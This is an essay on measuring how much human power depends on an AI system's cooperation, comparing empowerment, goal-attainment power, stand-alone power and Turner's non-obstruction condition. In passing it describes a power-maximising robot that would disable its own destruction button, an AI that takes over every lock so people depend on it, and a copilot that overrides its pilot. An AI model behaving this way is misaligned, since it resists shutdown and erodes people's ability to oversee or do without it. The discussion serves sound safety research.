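# Human power that depends on an AI system's cooperation, and human control that does not

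## What it means for a person's options to depend on an AI

People can do some things only while an AI system helps them or at least stays out of their way, but they could still do others if the system refused to help, turned against them or disappeared. The difference matters in AI safety because several researchers have proposed measuring how much power humans have and building AI systems that protect or increase it. Someone who measures power without making this distinction may count a person as powerful even though a single refusal by the system would leave that person unable to proceed.

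Suppose a woman works in a large building where a robot opens the doors. She says where she wants to go, the robot unlocks the way, and in years of working there she has never failed to reach a room. A man in the building next door can also go anywhere, because he carries a master key. A log of their movements would look much the same for both. The power to move around her building seems to be hers, since she picks the destination and always gets there, but it also seems to be the robot's, since nobody passes a door unless the robot acts. The log can't settle whose power it is, because it only covers days when the robot did as she asked. If the robot ever left a door shut, she would be stuck, and the man with the key doesn't face that risk.

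Heitzig and Potham (2025) simulated a small version of this building in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They put a simulated human behind a locked door that the human could not open. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go, and its only objective was to raise a measure of the human's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The assistant in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) similarly clears a path so that people can reach a goal on their own, rather than carrying them there. Once the path is clear, the human needs nothing more from the robot unless someone locks the door again, whereas the office robot has to do its part every time.

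Using an AI a great deal is different from depending on its goodwill. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out that if everyone has AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost power in any important sense. To tell whether they have, one would have to know what they could do if the AI stopped or started writing something else.

### Goals, options and policies

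In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a *goal* as a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as attained. "Be in the library" is the set of all states in which the woman is in the library, whatever the weather and whoever else is there. An *option* is a goal that she has some way of reaching, whether or not she wants to. In *Empowerment*, a survey of work on measuring control, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open. Heitzig and Potham count the goals a person might conceivably have and do not try to guess the real ones, which change and which nobody can reliably infer from behaviour.

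A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The robot's policy might be "open any door on request" or "open any door on request, but only until six o'clock". Both produce the same behaviour until six, so a good record is weaker evidence about a policy than it looks.

A *game form* describes what each participant can do and what results from each combination of actions, but not what anyone wants. Suppose a vault opens only if a woman and a robot turn their keys at the same time. The game form lists the four combinations of turning and not turning, and the vault opens in only one of them. It includes no prediction of what the robot will do, and therefore none of whether the vault will open. In a *stochastic* game form, which Heitzig and Potham use, a combination of actions can lead to any of several outcomes, each with a known probability.

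Adding policies to the game form lets us compute a *goal-attainment probability*, the chance that a person who tries to reach a given goal succeeds. If the woman turns her key, the probability for the goal "vault open" is 0.9 when the robot's policy is to turn its own key nine times in ten, and 0 when its policy is never to turn it, even though the woman, her key and the vault are the same in both cases.

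Researchers usually measure a person's total power in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty among *k* different goals has log₂ *k* bits, which is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach *k*. Two goals give one bit, and four give two. A person with only one attainable goal has zero bits, however good that goal is, because she has nothing to choose between. Bits from independent choices add together. If she can pick either of two coats and any of four lunches, she has eight combinations, or three bits, with one from the coats and two from the lunches.

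### Empowerment

The best-known measure of this family is older than the goal-based one and does not mention goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for one quantity that would be worth raising for a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a person with a bank account. Their candidate was the amount of control an agent has over what it will later perceive. They borrowed the mathematics from the theory of communication channels. The agent's actions are the message it sends, the world is the channel, and what its sensors pick up afterwards is the message it receives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

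$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \; I(A;\, S')$$

Here *A* is the agent's action, or its sequence of actions over several steps, and *S′* is the state of its sensors afterwards. The mutual information *I(A; S′)* is the average number of bits someone would learn about the action by seeing only the sensors. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions *p(a)* over the actions, so the result describes what the agent could do rather than what it does.

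The maze that Salge and colleagues use to illustrate empowerment gives a simple one-step example. An agent on a grid can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. When every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable places the agent can reach. On open floor it can reach five, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With walls on two sides it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. With walls on all four sides it can't leave its spot, so its empowerment is zero.

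The formula models only one agent. Klyubin and colleagues divide the world into the agent's sensor, its actuator and *R*, "the rest of the system", which includes walls, the weather and any robot. The agent has what they call, in quotation marks, "free will", meaning that the calculation lets it take any sequence of actions. Everything in *R* is described by a fixed table of probabilities for what follows each action. This works for a wall, but a robot that can change its decisions has no such table until somebody assumes a policy for it.

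A simple example shows how much depends on that assumption. A woman stands between two rooms, says "left" or "right", and a robot takes her to one of them.

- If the robot always obeys, she has 1 bit.
- If it goes to the wrong room one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, although her chance of reaching the room she names is still 0.9.
- If it ignores her and tosses a coin, she has zero bits, although she ends up in the room she wanted half the time.
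- If it always goes to the opposite room, she is back at 1 bit, because once she knows this she can ask for the room she does not want.

So empowerment measures influence, not obedience or success. It also doesn't depend on why the robot goes wrong: a sticky wheel and deliberate disobedience give the same 0.53 if they spoil the same share of trips. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, acknowledge something similar, that noise in the world, another agent's unpredictability and errors in one's own model all lower empowerment in the same way. The measure therefore leaves out much of what a person would need to know to tell whether her freedom depends on a machine's choices.

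What she knows also matters. The same forum post imagines an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The remote has enormous channel capacity, but the person holding it has little power in any ordinary sense. This is one reason Heitzig and Potham prefer to count attainable goals, using a model of how people with limited knowledge and a tendency to make mistakes would pursue them. The two measures agree on log₂ *k* when a fully rational person can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain, but both require an assumption about the robot.

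In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser barrier stops a human but does not harm a robot, whose body can block the beam. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the human can then walk past. The calculation is correct, but it counts this passage as part of the human's control even though the way stays open only as long as the robot stays there.

Another of their simulations reverses the roles, with a robot that shuts down whenever a human comes within a set distance. They compute the robot's empowerment under two assumptions about where the human will walk. The values near the human differ between the two, although everything else in the simulation is the same. They also describe a dungeon game, studied by Guckelsberger and colleagues, in which a computer-controlled companion kept out of the player's line of fire because its model treated every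 action of the player as equally likely, including shooting it. When the researchers added a "trust" assumption, that the player would never choose to kill it, the companion became less inclined to flee. The player's bow was still as dangerous, so the companion's safety now depended on what the player was assumed to want.

Researchers know about this gap in the definition. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, extended the underlying model of perception and action to several agents, yet Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, still write that the single-agent formula "does not extend directly to multiple interacting agents". Their extension treats the other agents' actions as interference when it evaluates how much control an agent has, then holds those actions at zero when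 the agent picks its next move. These approximations work for pendulums and flocks, but neither represents a doorkeeper who might refuse. The single-agent version remains the usual starting point, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) gives it as the typical definition.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) probably give the most explicit treatment of this dependence in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, their study of how an assistant that helps one person can take control away from a bystander. They write the assistant's policy into the formula, so a person's empowerment is always conditional on how the assistant behaves. They also drop the maximum and use the information that people's actions carry under their actual behaviour. They point out that a place can remain accessible while access is "entirely facilitated by other agents or external forces", a loss of control that a count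 of reachable states would miss. Anyone using their formula has to state which policy they assume, though the formula does not determine which policy is the right one.

### Refusal, opposition and absence

The obvious choice is to assume that the AI will follow its expected policy, which is usually cooperative. That expectation can fail in three quite different ways, which are easy to confuse.

An AI may refuse to help. Suppose a woman relies on a robot to open doors, and the robot is present and understands her request but leaves the door shut. She is left with only what she can do unaided, though she can ask again, argue, or offer something in return. The robot may also refuse selectively, opening every door except the one to the room with its own power supply.

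An AI may act against a person by closing off options she would have had without it, such as by barring a door she has always opened herself. How much she could lose depends on what the AI can do, so measuring the loss requires first listing the AI's possible actions. It also depends on what the AI knows, because a robot that can see which door she is heading for needs to block only that one.

The AI may also be gone, because it broke down, someone switched it off, or the company that ran it closed. It then no longer opens or bars anything. She can't persuade it, but it won't resist the locksmith either. Her options depend on how the AI left things, and can also depend on whether its body is still there. If someone switches off a robot while it is standing in Salge and Polani's laser beam, its body goes on blocking the beam, but the beam becomes a barrier again if someone carries the robot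 away.

Refusing, hindering and resisting are forms of *noncooperation*. In *removal*, the AI does nothing at all. A refusal and a removal may look identical to a person standing in front of a shut door, but they differ as soon as she tries to get it open.

### The eight rooms

We can distinguish these cases with a numerical example. Suppose a person is in a hallway with doors to eight rooms. She can open four of the doors herself, and only an AI can open the other four. The AI can also bar two of the doors she can open.

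| Rooms | What the person can do | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Open the door | Nothing |
| 3 and 4 | Open the door, unless the AI has barred it | Bar the door |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Nothing | Open the door |

There are eight goals, each of which is to end up in a different room. If she is still in the hallway at the end, she has attained none of them. She knows which door is which and makes no mistakes. No door is barred at the start. When she heads for a room, the AI sees which one and can bar room 3, room 4, both, or neither before she gets there. She cannot lift a bar or force a lock, and nobody else is in the building.

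The table is a game form, so it doesn't specify what the AI will do. It fits an AI that opens every door on request and never bars a room, one that leaves rooms 5 to 8 shut and does nothing else, and one that bars room 3 only when she walks towards it. How much power she has depends on whether one assumes that the AI behaves as expected, is gone, or does the worst it can, and each assumption gives a different answer.

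## Computing human power from how the AI is expected to behave

The simplest assumption is that the AI will go on behaving as people expect. We can then calculate someone's power by using the building, the person and the AI's policy to predict which goals she would reach if she tried. This is her *conditional power*, or what she can achieve if the AI behaves as expected. Heitzig and Potham set out a detailed version in their 2026 paper, starting with a single goal and then combining all the goals a person might have.

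### The chance of attaining one goal

For each goal *g* and each state of the world *s*, they define a person's *goal-attainment capability*, C:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g \\ \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi_h(g),\,\pi_{-h},\,\pi_r}\left[\,C_g(s')\,\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Her capability is 1 if she has attained the goal and 0 if the process has ended without her attaining it. In any other state, it is the average capability over the possible next states *s′*, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so her capability is slightly lower for goals that take her longer. The probability of each next state depends on what she would do if she had this goal, π_h(g), what other people do, π_-h, and the AI's policy, π_r.

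Suppose a woman wants to be in a library that only a robot can unlock. The robot's policy is to unlock it with probability 0.9 when she asks, and otherwise to leave it locked for good. Asking takes her one step and walking in takes another. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, her capability is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.88. Without the discount, it would be 0.9, the probability that she reaches her goal.

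Heitzig and Potham deliberately put the AI's policy into the formula. One of their axioms requires C to depend only on how likely each course of events is, given everyone's policies, including the AI's. The axioms narrow down the formula but don't fully determine it, so they chose the simplest version that fits, which they call a pragmatic choice.

The AI's policy depends on the state of the world but not on the woman's goal. The robot can react when she asks to go to the library, but it can't respond to her wish to go there until she acts on it. Her behaviour doesn't depend on the robot's plans, because she can't see them and can only learn from what it has done so far.

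### Adding up the goals

To get a person's power in bits, Heitzig and Potham combine her capabilities for all her possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

If she is sure to attain whichever of *k* goals she chooses, each goal adds 1 to the sum, and *I* is log₂ *k*. The exponent ζ (zeta) matters only when she can't be sure. An exponent above 1 shrinks these probabilities, and shrinks small ones proportionally more. With ζ = 2, a 0.9 counts as 0.81, a 0.5 as 0.25 and a 0.1 as 0.01. Someone who is sure to attain whichever of two goals she chooses has 1 bit. Someone who has four possible goals, and a 0.5 chance of attaining whichever she chooses, has a sum of 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is zero bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

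An axiom that Heitzig and Potham call "reliability preference" requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. Under this axiom, a person's power must rise when some probability moves from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain. The axiom doesn't determine how far above 1 ζ should be, and their main argument for 2 is symmetry. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes happens has log₂ *k* bits of power. If all *k* outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. They argue that this second case should be as far below zero as full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2. The argument is not compelling, since any other exponent above 1 also satisfies their axioms.

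The robot from the previous section that takes a woman to one of two rooms makes it easy to compare *I* with empowerment.

| What the robot does | Chance that she reaches the room she wants | Empowerment | *I* with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Goes to the wrong room one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Ignores her and tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 bits | −1 bit |
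| Always goes to the opposite room, and she knows it | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a fully rational person making one choice among single outcomes, *I* is never lower than empowerment if ζ = 1. It can be lower if ζ = 2, as the coin example shows. With the coin-tossing robot, her empowerment is zero, while *I* also subtracts something because she does not control the outcome.

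The two measures agree in the last row only because she knows what the robot does. If she didn't know, she would name the room she wanted and end up in the other one. Her capability would be 0 for both rooms, but her empowerment would still be 1 bit.

Modelling people's mistakes also implies that a person can have too many options. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants, whichever it is, as any particular other one. Offered 19 options, she picks the right one a little over half the time and has about 2.4 bits of power. Offered 100, she picks the right one only 17% of the time and has about 1.5 bits. Her power is highest with 19 options, but a robot that maximised her empowerment would offer as many as it could.

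### The eight rooms with a helpful AI

In the building with eight rooms, the person can open four of the doors herself and needs the AI for the other four. If only the rooms count as goals and there is no discount, the calculation takes one line.

Suppose the AI opens every door on request and never bars one. She can be sure of reaching any of the eight rooms, so her conditional power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now suppose the AI plans to leave rooms 5 to 8 shut and do nothing else. Her capability is still 1 for each of the first four rooms but 0 for the others, so her conditional power falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. She loses that bit as soon as the AI's plan changes, even though the locks, her abilities and her information are the same and the AI has not yet refused a request. She may not find out until she asks for room 5.

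Other plans give values in between. If the AI opens its doors nine times in ten, she has log₂ (4 + 4 × 0.81), or about 2.86 bits. If it opens them half the time, she has about 2.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham would also count staying in the hallway, because they require every state to belong to at least one goal. That would give her about 3.17 bits with the helpful AI and 2.32 bits with the one that keeps its doors shut. This requirement also prevents *I* from falling below zero, as it did with the coin.

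Two helpful AIs can leave her with the same 3 bits in different ways. One might prop all eight doors open for good and leave the building, while the other might stand in the hallway and open doors whenever she asks. With discounting, she would have slightly less power in the second case if asking took an extra step or if the AI sometimes made mistakes. Those differences reflect delay and error, so an AI that was quick and never made mistakes could hold every key to her building without reducing her conditional power at all.

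### A robot that learned to raise human power

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained the key-fetching robot on an earlier form of this measure, also with ζ = 2. Every open cell on a small grid counted as a possible goal for the simulated human, whose real goal was one particular cell beyond the locked door. The human first learned to head for each possible goal, on the cautious assumption that the robot would do the worst thing it had not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham then kept the human's behaviour fixed while the robot learned by trial and error, with a reward that rose with the human's power.

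They calculated that power using the robot's actual policy instead of the cautious assumption. The robot could therefore earn a higher reward by changing the grid, for example by unlocking a door, or by changing what it would do later.

The five training runs used different random seeds, and all ended with the robot clearing the way. The robot's estimates of its own long-term reward rose most for actions that let the human reach new areas. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to help without guessing a person's goal.

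The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one map with one simulated human. Heitzig and Potham did not train a robot with a different objective on the same map, so one that maximised plain empowerment might have learned the same behaviour. The human could not open the door, so the robot had no chance to hand over the key. The experiment therefore can't show whether the robot would make people independent if it could, or keep them dependent on it to open doors. Heitzig and Potham write that tests with real people are still "crucially needed". Their 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves such tests to later work.

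### Assistants that raise empowerment

Researchers had already built assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment. Their methods for calculating empowerment make different assumptions about what the assistant is doing.

*AvE* (2020) illustrates its approach with a robot that operates four doors. The robot opens two and leaves the other two shut, because one is too small for the person and the other leads somewhere she can already go. The paper uses the standard empowerment formula, which varies only the person's own actions.

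The researchers tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human and only the assistant could move them. To estimate the human's empowerment, they sampled 1,000 trajectories and counted the distinct final states of the human and the blocks. They don't say whether the assistant also moved during those trajectories. The formula suggests that it didn't, but then counting the blocks' final positions would add nothing, because only the assistant could move them. When blocks surrounded the human in the middle of the grid, the empowerment-based assistant freed the human to reach the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal, with every cell as a candidate, failed in half of the trials, sometimes because it put a block on the goal.

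They also ran a study in which 20 people played a video game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot steering the same craft. During training, the copilot received a bonus based on how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random trajectories. The bonus measures how easy the craft is to move, but it doesn't separate the pilot's control from the copilot's or use the copilot's learned policy. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft easy to control in principle but took control away from the pilot.

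Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, clearly treat the assistant as acting. They measure what they call *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's current action carries about later states when both the person and the assistant follow their current policies. Like the formula of Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, their measure leaves out the maximum.

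They tested their assistant with simulated humans in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook together. In the smallest kitchen, it scored 91 points on average, against 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the human's goal. In another kitchen, it waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added a second onion to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead gave the human's choice of pot more influence, which would disappear if the assistant stopped following.

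In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. If the next piece of a program is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant might as well do it. They used a language model to find the longest predictable continuation at many points in existing programs, then trained the assistant to write that much and stop, with the aim of leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

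Their estimate of empowerment is based on how hard it is to predict the programmer's next *token*, a word or part of a word. The texts they used had no assistant taking part, and the calculation leaves out anything the assistant might suggest later, so in effect it treats the assistant as passive once its suggestion ends.

Eighteen programmers then tried this assistant and a version of the same language model that lacked the training and could write at most 20 tokens at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained one. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and they were roughly half as long, so some participants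 may have liked it because it interrupted them less. Both assistants kept working, so the comparison doesn't show what the programmers would lose if the suggestions stopped.

### What the forecast is good for

Conditional power is the right quantity for working out what people will be able to do. If the AI in the hallway will open every door tomorrow, the person can plan to use all eight rooms, and telling her that she has only four would be bad advice. People treat each other the same way. Someone looking for a flat assumes she can get to work by bus, even though the drivers could strike.

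Including the AI's policy in the measure of human power also gives an AI trained to raise that measure a reason to be helpful. If the measure left out the policy, an AI that opens a door on request and one that refuses would get the same score, so the AI would gain nothing by opening the door when someone asked. When the policy is included, the score rises if the AI becomes more reliable or easier to direct.

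Heitzig and Potham give an example in which this leads to sensible caution. A person tells a robot which of two jobs to do, but she gives the wrong order 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, her capability for either job is about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once. If it asks her to confirm and starts again when her answers don't match, her capability rises to about 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the extra delay would reduce her capability more than preventing further mistakes would raise it, so the robot asks for only one confirmation before obeying.

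Myers and colleagues prove more generally that high effective empowerment guarantees that people do at least reasonably well on average at getting what they want, if the assistant looks far enough ahead and people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. Those are strong assumptions, and the guarantee covers what people get while that assistant is working with them.

### When an AI counts its own goodwill

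The same feature becomes a problem when an AI uses the measure to judge how much power it is leaving to people. The AI can raise a person's score from 2 bits to 3 just by intending to open her doors. If it keeps to that plan, the score is accurate, but the third bit depends entirely on the AI's willingness to help. Giving her the keys would not raise the score further, and if handing them over took time, the AI would have a slight reason not to.

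The AI's forecast of its own behaviour could also be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI might fall into wishful thinking by learning a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, particularly of how humans behave. An AI that was too optimistic about its own future behaviour would likewise overestimate human power.

The measure also leaves out what the AI could do with its own growing power. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens boxes of switches, each controlling a separate feature of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. Suppose a box has ten switches and four are readable. The robot hands over those four, which gives the human four more bits of power, and keeps the other six, because passing on switches the human can't use would only delay the next box. Human power rises with every box, but the robot's rises faster.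 Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people are gaining power too. It looks more worrying if the robot's switches can undo what the human's switches do. Their example excludes this possibility by making every switch independent.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has suggested that an AI with the goal of empowering humans might be *corrigible*, meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off, if someone could find the right definition of empowerment. He points out that an AI that simply maximised people's power might never let them use it, since using a resource for one purpose usually means giving up others. Ngo instead proposes measuring how well people would do, on average, if they had goals drawn from a wide range. An AI that never let anyone use their resources would then score badly, because people who pursued those goals would fail. Heitzig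 and Potham's C is similarly defined as the chance that a person would succeed if she had a particular goal and acted on it.

Ngo also sees a difficulty with his proposal. Taken literally, it depends on what would happen if a person's goals suddenly changed, so the AI's best policy might be to wait for such a change and then pursue the new goals as hard as it could. People would count as powerful because the AI would do anything for them. Heitzig and Potham's formula rules out this extreme case, since their AI can't see a person's goal and has to wait for her to act. But an AI that carried out every request would come close to it. Ngo accepts that many concepts become fragile when applied to a superintelligence, though he thinks empowerment could hold up longer than corrigibility.

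If the AI were corrigible, the woman in the hallway could switch it off even though she would then lose four rooms. An AI that maximises her conditional power can have a reason to prevent that. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. They acknowledge that the robot would need a further change to make it reduce people's dependence on it, such as assuming a small chance that it will break down or turn against people.

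## Computing human power with the AI removed

The conditional power of the woman in the hallway is the same whether the AI props open all eight doors and leaves, or stays and opens them on request. Her *stand-alone power*, which is what she could still do if the AI did nothing from now on, differs between the two cases. It is still 3 bits if the AI has propped the doors open, but if the AI opens them on request, she has only the doors she can open herself.

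The calculation needs one change to Heitzig and Potham's formulas. We replace the AI's policy, π_r, with a policy ∅ that passes at every step, and leave the rest as it was:

$$C^{\varnothing}_g(s) = \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi_h(g),\,\pi_{-h},\,\varnothing}\left[\,C^{\varnothing}_g(s')\,\right], \qquad I^{\varnothing}(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^{\varnothing}_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The values for attained goals and final states don't change. Heitzig and Potham describe a "defunct" robot that also passes at every step, but they suggest it as something for the robot to plan around, not as a second figure for human power.

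In the original eight rooms, an AI that passes neither opens nor bars doors. The woman can then reach rooms 1 to 4 for certain and cannot reach rooms 5 to 8, so her stand-alone power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This figure does not depend on which doors the AI had planned to open, because the calculation leaves its plan out. With the helpful AI she has 3 bits, so she would lose one if it disappeared. If the AI instead keeps its own four doors shut and always bars rooms 3 and 4, she has 1 bit and would gain another if it disappeared.

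We also have to decide whether she knows that the AI has gone. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, a locksmith could open room 5. She calls the locksmith if she knows the AI has gone, but if she thinks it is just being slow, she may keep asking and never get in. She might work it out after a few unanswered requests, but we would also have to assume how quickly.

### Four ways for an AI to be gone

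"Without the AI" can mean several things, and they give different answers.

Removing the AI can mean that nobody ever built it. Suppose a porter used to keep the keys to rooms 5 to 8, and the owners dismissed the porter when they bought the AI. Without the AI, the woman could still ask the porter and would have 3 bits, although she would depend on the porter's goodwill instead. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a world in which the AI exists but nobody manages to turn it on. They imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI can estimate what the world would be like if the signal had failed. By then the owners have already dismissed the porter, so the woman has only 2 bits. Armstrong and Levinstein add in a footnote that people whose AI failed to start would probably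 just try again, so they would soon have a working AI.

Removing the AI can also mean that it vanishes today but everything it has already done stays in place, including doors it has propped open and bars it has put up. If it barred rooms 3 and 4 yesterday and vanishes this morning, she has 1 bit of power, since she can't lift the bars.

If the AI is only paused, she may be able to wait for it. Suppose it returns as helpful as before. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, and counting only the delay from the pause, she has about 2.86 bits if it returns after ten steps and about 2.18 if it returns after 100. Waiting doesn't help if she needs something from room 6 tonight. Heitzig and Potham treat pausing differently in their example of a robot with two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. A human who has *x* bits after destroying the robot has *x* + 1 bits while it is paused, because she can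 still choose whether to restart it. They assume that her power over everything else is the same *x* in both cases, so the robot's possible return adds only that one bit.

The last possibility is that the AI disappears after people have spent years arranging their lives around it. Suppose it has always led the woman to whichever room she wanted, and she has forgotten the way to rooms 1 and 2. She can still open both doors but can't find them by herself, so she can reach only rooms 3 and 4, and her stand-alone power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she would find either forgotten room half the time, her stand-alone power is log₂ (2 + 2 × 0.25), or about 1.3 bits.

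| What "without the AI" means | What she can reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody built it, and the porter still has the keys | All eight rooms | 3 bits |
| It is paused for ten steps | Four rooms now, four later | 2.86 bits |
| It vanishes soon after it was installed | Rooms 1 to 4 | 2 bits |
| It vanishes after she has forgotten the way to two rooms | Rooms 3 and 4 | 1 bit |

Her conditional power is still 3 bits, as it was on the day the owners installed the AI, but her stand-alone power has halved. Someone who tracked only conditional power would have missed this loss. That is the best reason to calculate stand-alone power repeatedly and not just once, when the AI arrives. How much skill people lose in this way is an empirical question.

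The right version depends on the purpose. To decide whether installing the AI was a good idea, the owners should compare today with a world where nobody built it. Someone planning for a power cut or a bankruptcy needs to know what would happen if the AI vanished today, and over what period. Without the AI, the woman would have 1 bit this afternoon, but if she could relearn the way to rooms 1 and 2 in a month, she would be back to 2 bits by then.

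### Non-obstruction

In 2020, the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a condition that compares people's prospects with and without an AI, one goal at a time. An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals *S* if, for every goal in the set, people do at least as well with the AI on as with it off:

$$\forall P \in S: \quad V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi_{AI}) \;\geq\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi_{AI})$$

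Here *P* is a goal, which Turner represents as a score for each possible outcome, and pol(*P*) is what the human would do to pursue it. *V* is the score the human can expect, given the AI's policy, π_AI. If the goal is just to reach a certain room, the score is 1 or 0 and *V* is the probability of getting there.

Turner illustrates the problem with a small game. If the human leaves the AI off, she can choose between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, pancakes also become available, but the AI makes the choice. The AI has only one policy, which can't depend directly on what she wants, so it obstructs some goals whichever food it always picks. If it always picks pancakes, for example, it obstructs anyone who would rather have a dog. To be non-obstructive for all these goals, it has to leave some of the choice to her, because her actions can depend on her goal.

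Checking each goal separately is stricter than comparing total power. Suppose the AI opens rooms 5 to 8 on request but keeps rooms 3 and 4 barred. The woman can reach six rooms, which gives her about 2.58 bits, compared with 2 bits without the AI. Her total is higher, but the AI still obstructs her, because she could walk into rooms 3 and 4 if the AI were off.

Now suppose a benevolent AI replaces every door handle in the building with a lock that only it can work, including the handles on the four doors she used to open herself. It always opens any door she asks for. With the AI on, she can reach all eight rooms. If nobody had turned it on, she could have reached four. She does at least as well for every room, so the AI is non-obstructive. Yet if it vanished now, she could not enter any room. If we count staying in the hallway as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham would, she would have one attainable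 goal and zero bits of power.

So an AI can satisfy non-obstruction while holding all the power, as long as it lets people direct how it uses that power. The condition compares what people can do with the AI's cooperation to what they could have done without the AI, but it doesn't limit how much power the AI could take away from them. Turner accepts this, and thinks it would be odd to call an AI "incorrigible" if it greatly empowered people and let them determine their future, even if they could not correct it. But the argument assumes that people's prospects with the AI are as good as they look, which is hard to establish in advance, so Turner would still want to be able to correct the AI in practice.

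Some well-meaning AIs would fail. Turner points out that a dictator AI aligned with people's initial values would obstruct most other goals. If the AI in the building took the woman to room 1 every day because she wanted to go there when it was installed, it would obstruct her if she later wanted to go to room 2. The result also depends on which goals are in the set *S*. If one of them is to enter room 1 without asking anyone, the AI that took over the locks fails, because she could do that before the takeover. Turner wants to leave out silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI, which every AI obstructs. But wanting to open one's own door is not silly, and someone who cares about independence would include it.

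The condition also depends on what "off" means once the AI has been running for a while. Turner says that, strictly, the condition should hold in every situation that can follow from turning the AI on, but sets this complication aside. If "off" means that the AI vanishes today, the condition becomes easier to satisfy as people grow more dependent on it. In the building where the AI has taken over every lock, the woman can enter no rooms without it, so it could open only one door for her and still pass. If "off" means that nobody ever turned the AI on, it must keep giving her access to at least rooms 1 to 4. That version is safer, but as the years go by, it becomes harder to say what the world would have been like without the AI.

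The world without the AI may also be terrible for other reasons. Turner notes that if a hostile AI would soon have killed everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first counts as non-obstructive. Another objection is that people in the "off" world might keep trying to restart the AI or build a similar one, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's footnote. Turner answers such cases by limiting the comparison to what people could achieve by their own efforts within a reasonable period, such as a month or a year. This limit seems sensible for judging one product among many, but it would hide any loss that takes longer to appear.

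Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse non-obstruction alongside *shutdown instructability*, a formal variant of corrigibility. They show that shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy and leads the AI to shut down when it should. They also prove that an AI obeys shutdown instructions if it remains non-obstructive across a wide range of changes to the human's behaviour and preferences. This is a much stronger requirement than passing Turner's comparison once, for one person as she currently behaves.

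### How impact measures define doing nothing

Researchers who work on *impact measures* have faced the same choice. An impact measure penalises an AI for changing the world more than its task requires, usually by comparing the actual world with a *baseline* in which the AI does nothing. Two well-known measures are *relative reachability*, which penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach, and *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other objectives. Heitzig and Potham point out that both measure what the AI could do, not what humans could do. The measures' baselines are still useful here because each defines removing an AI in a different way.

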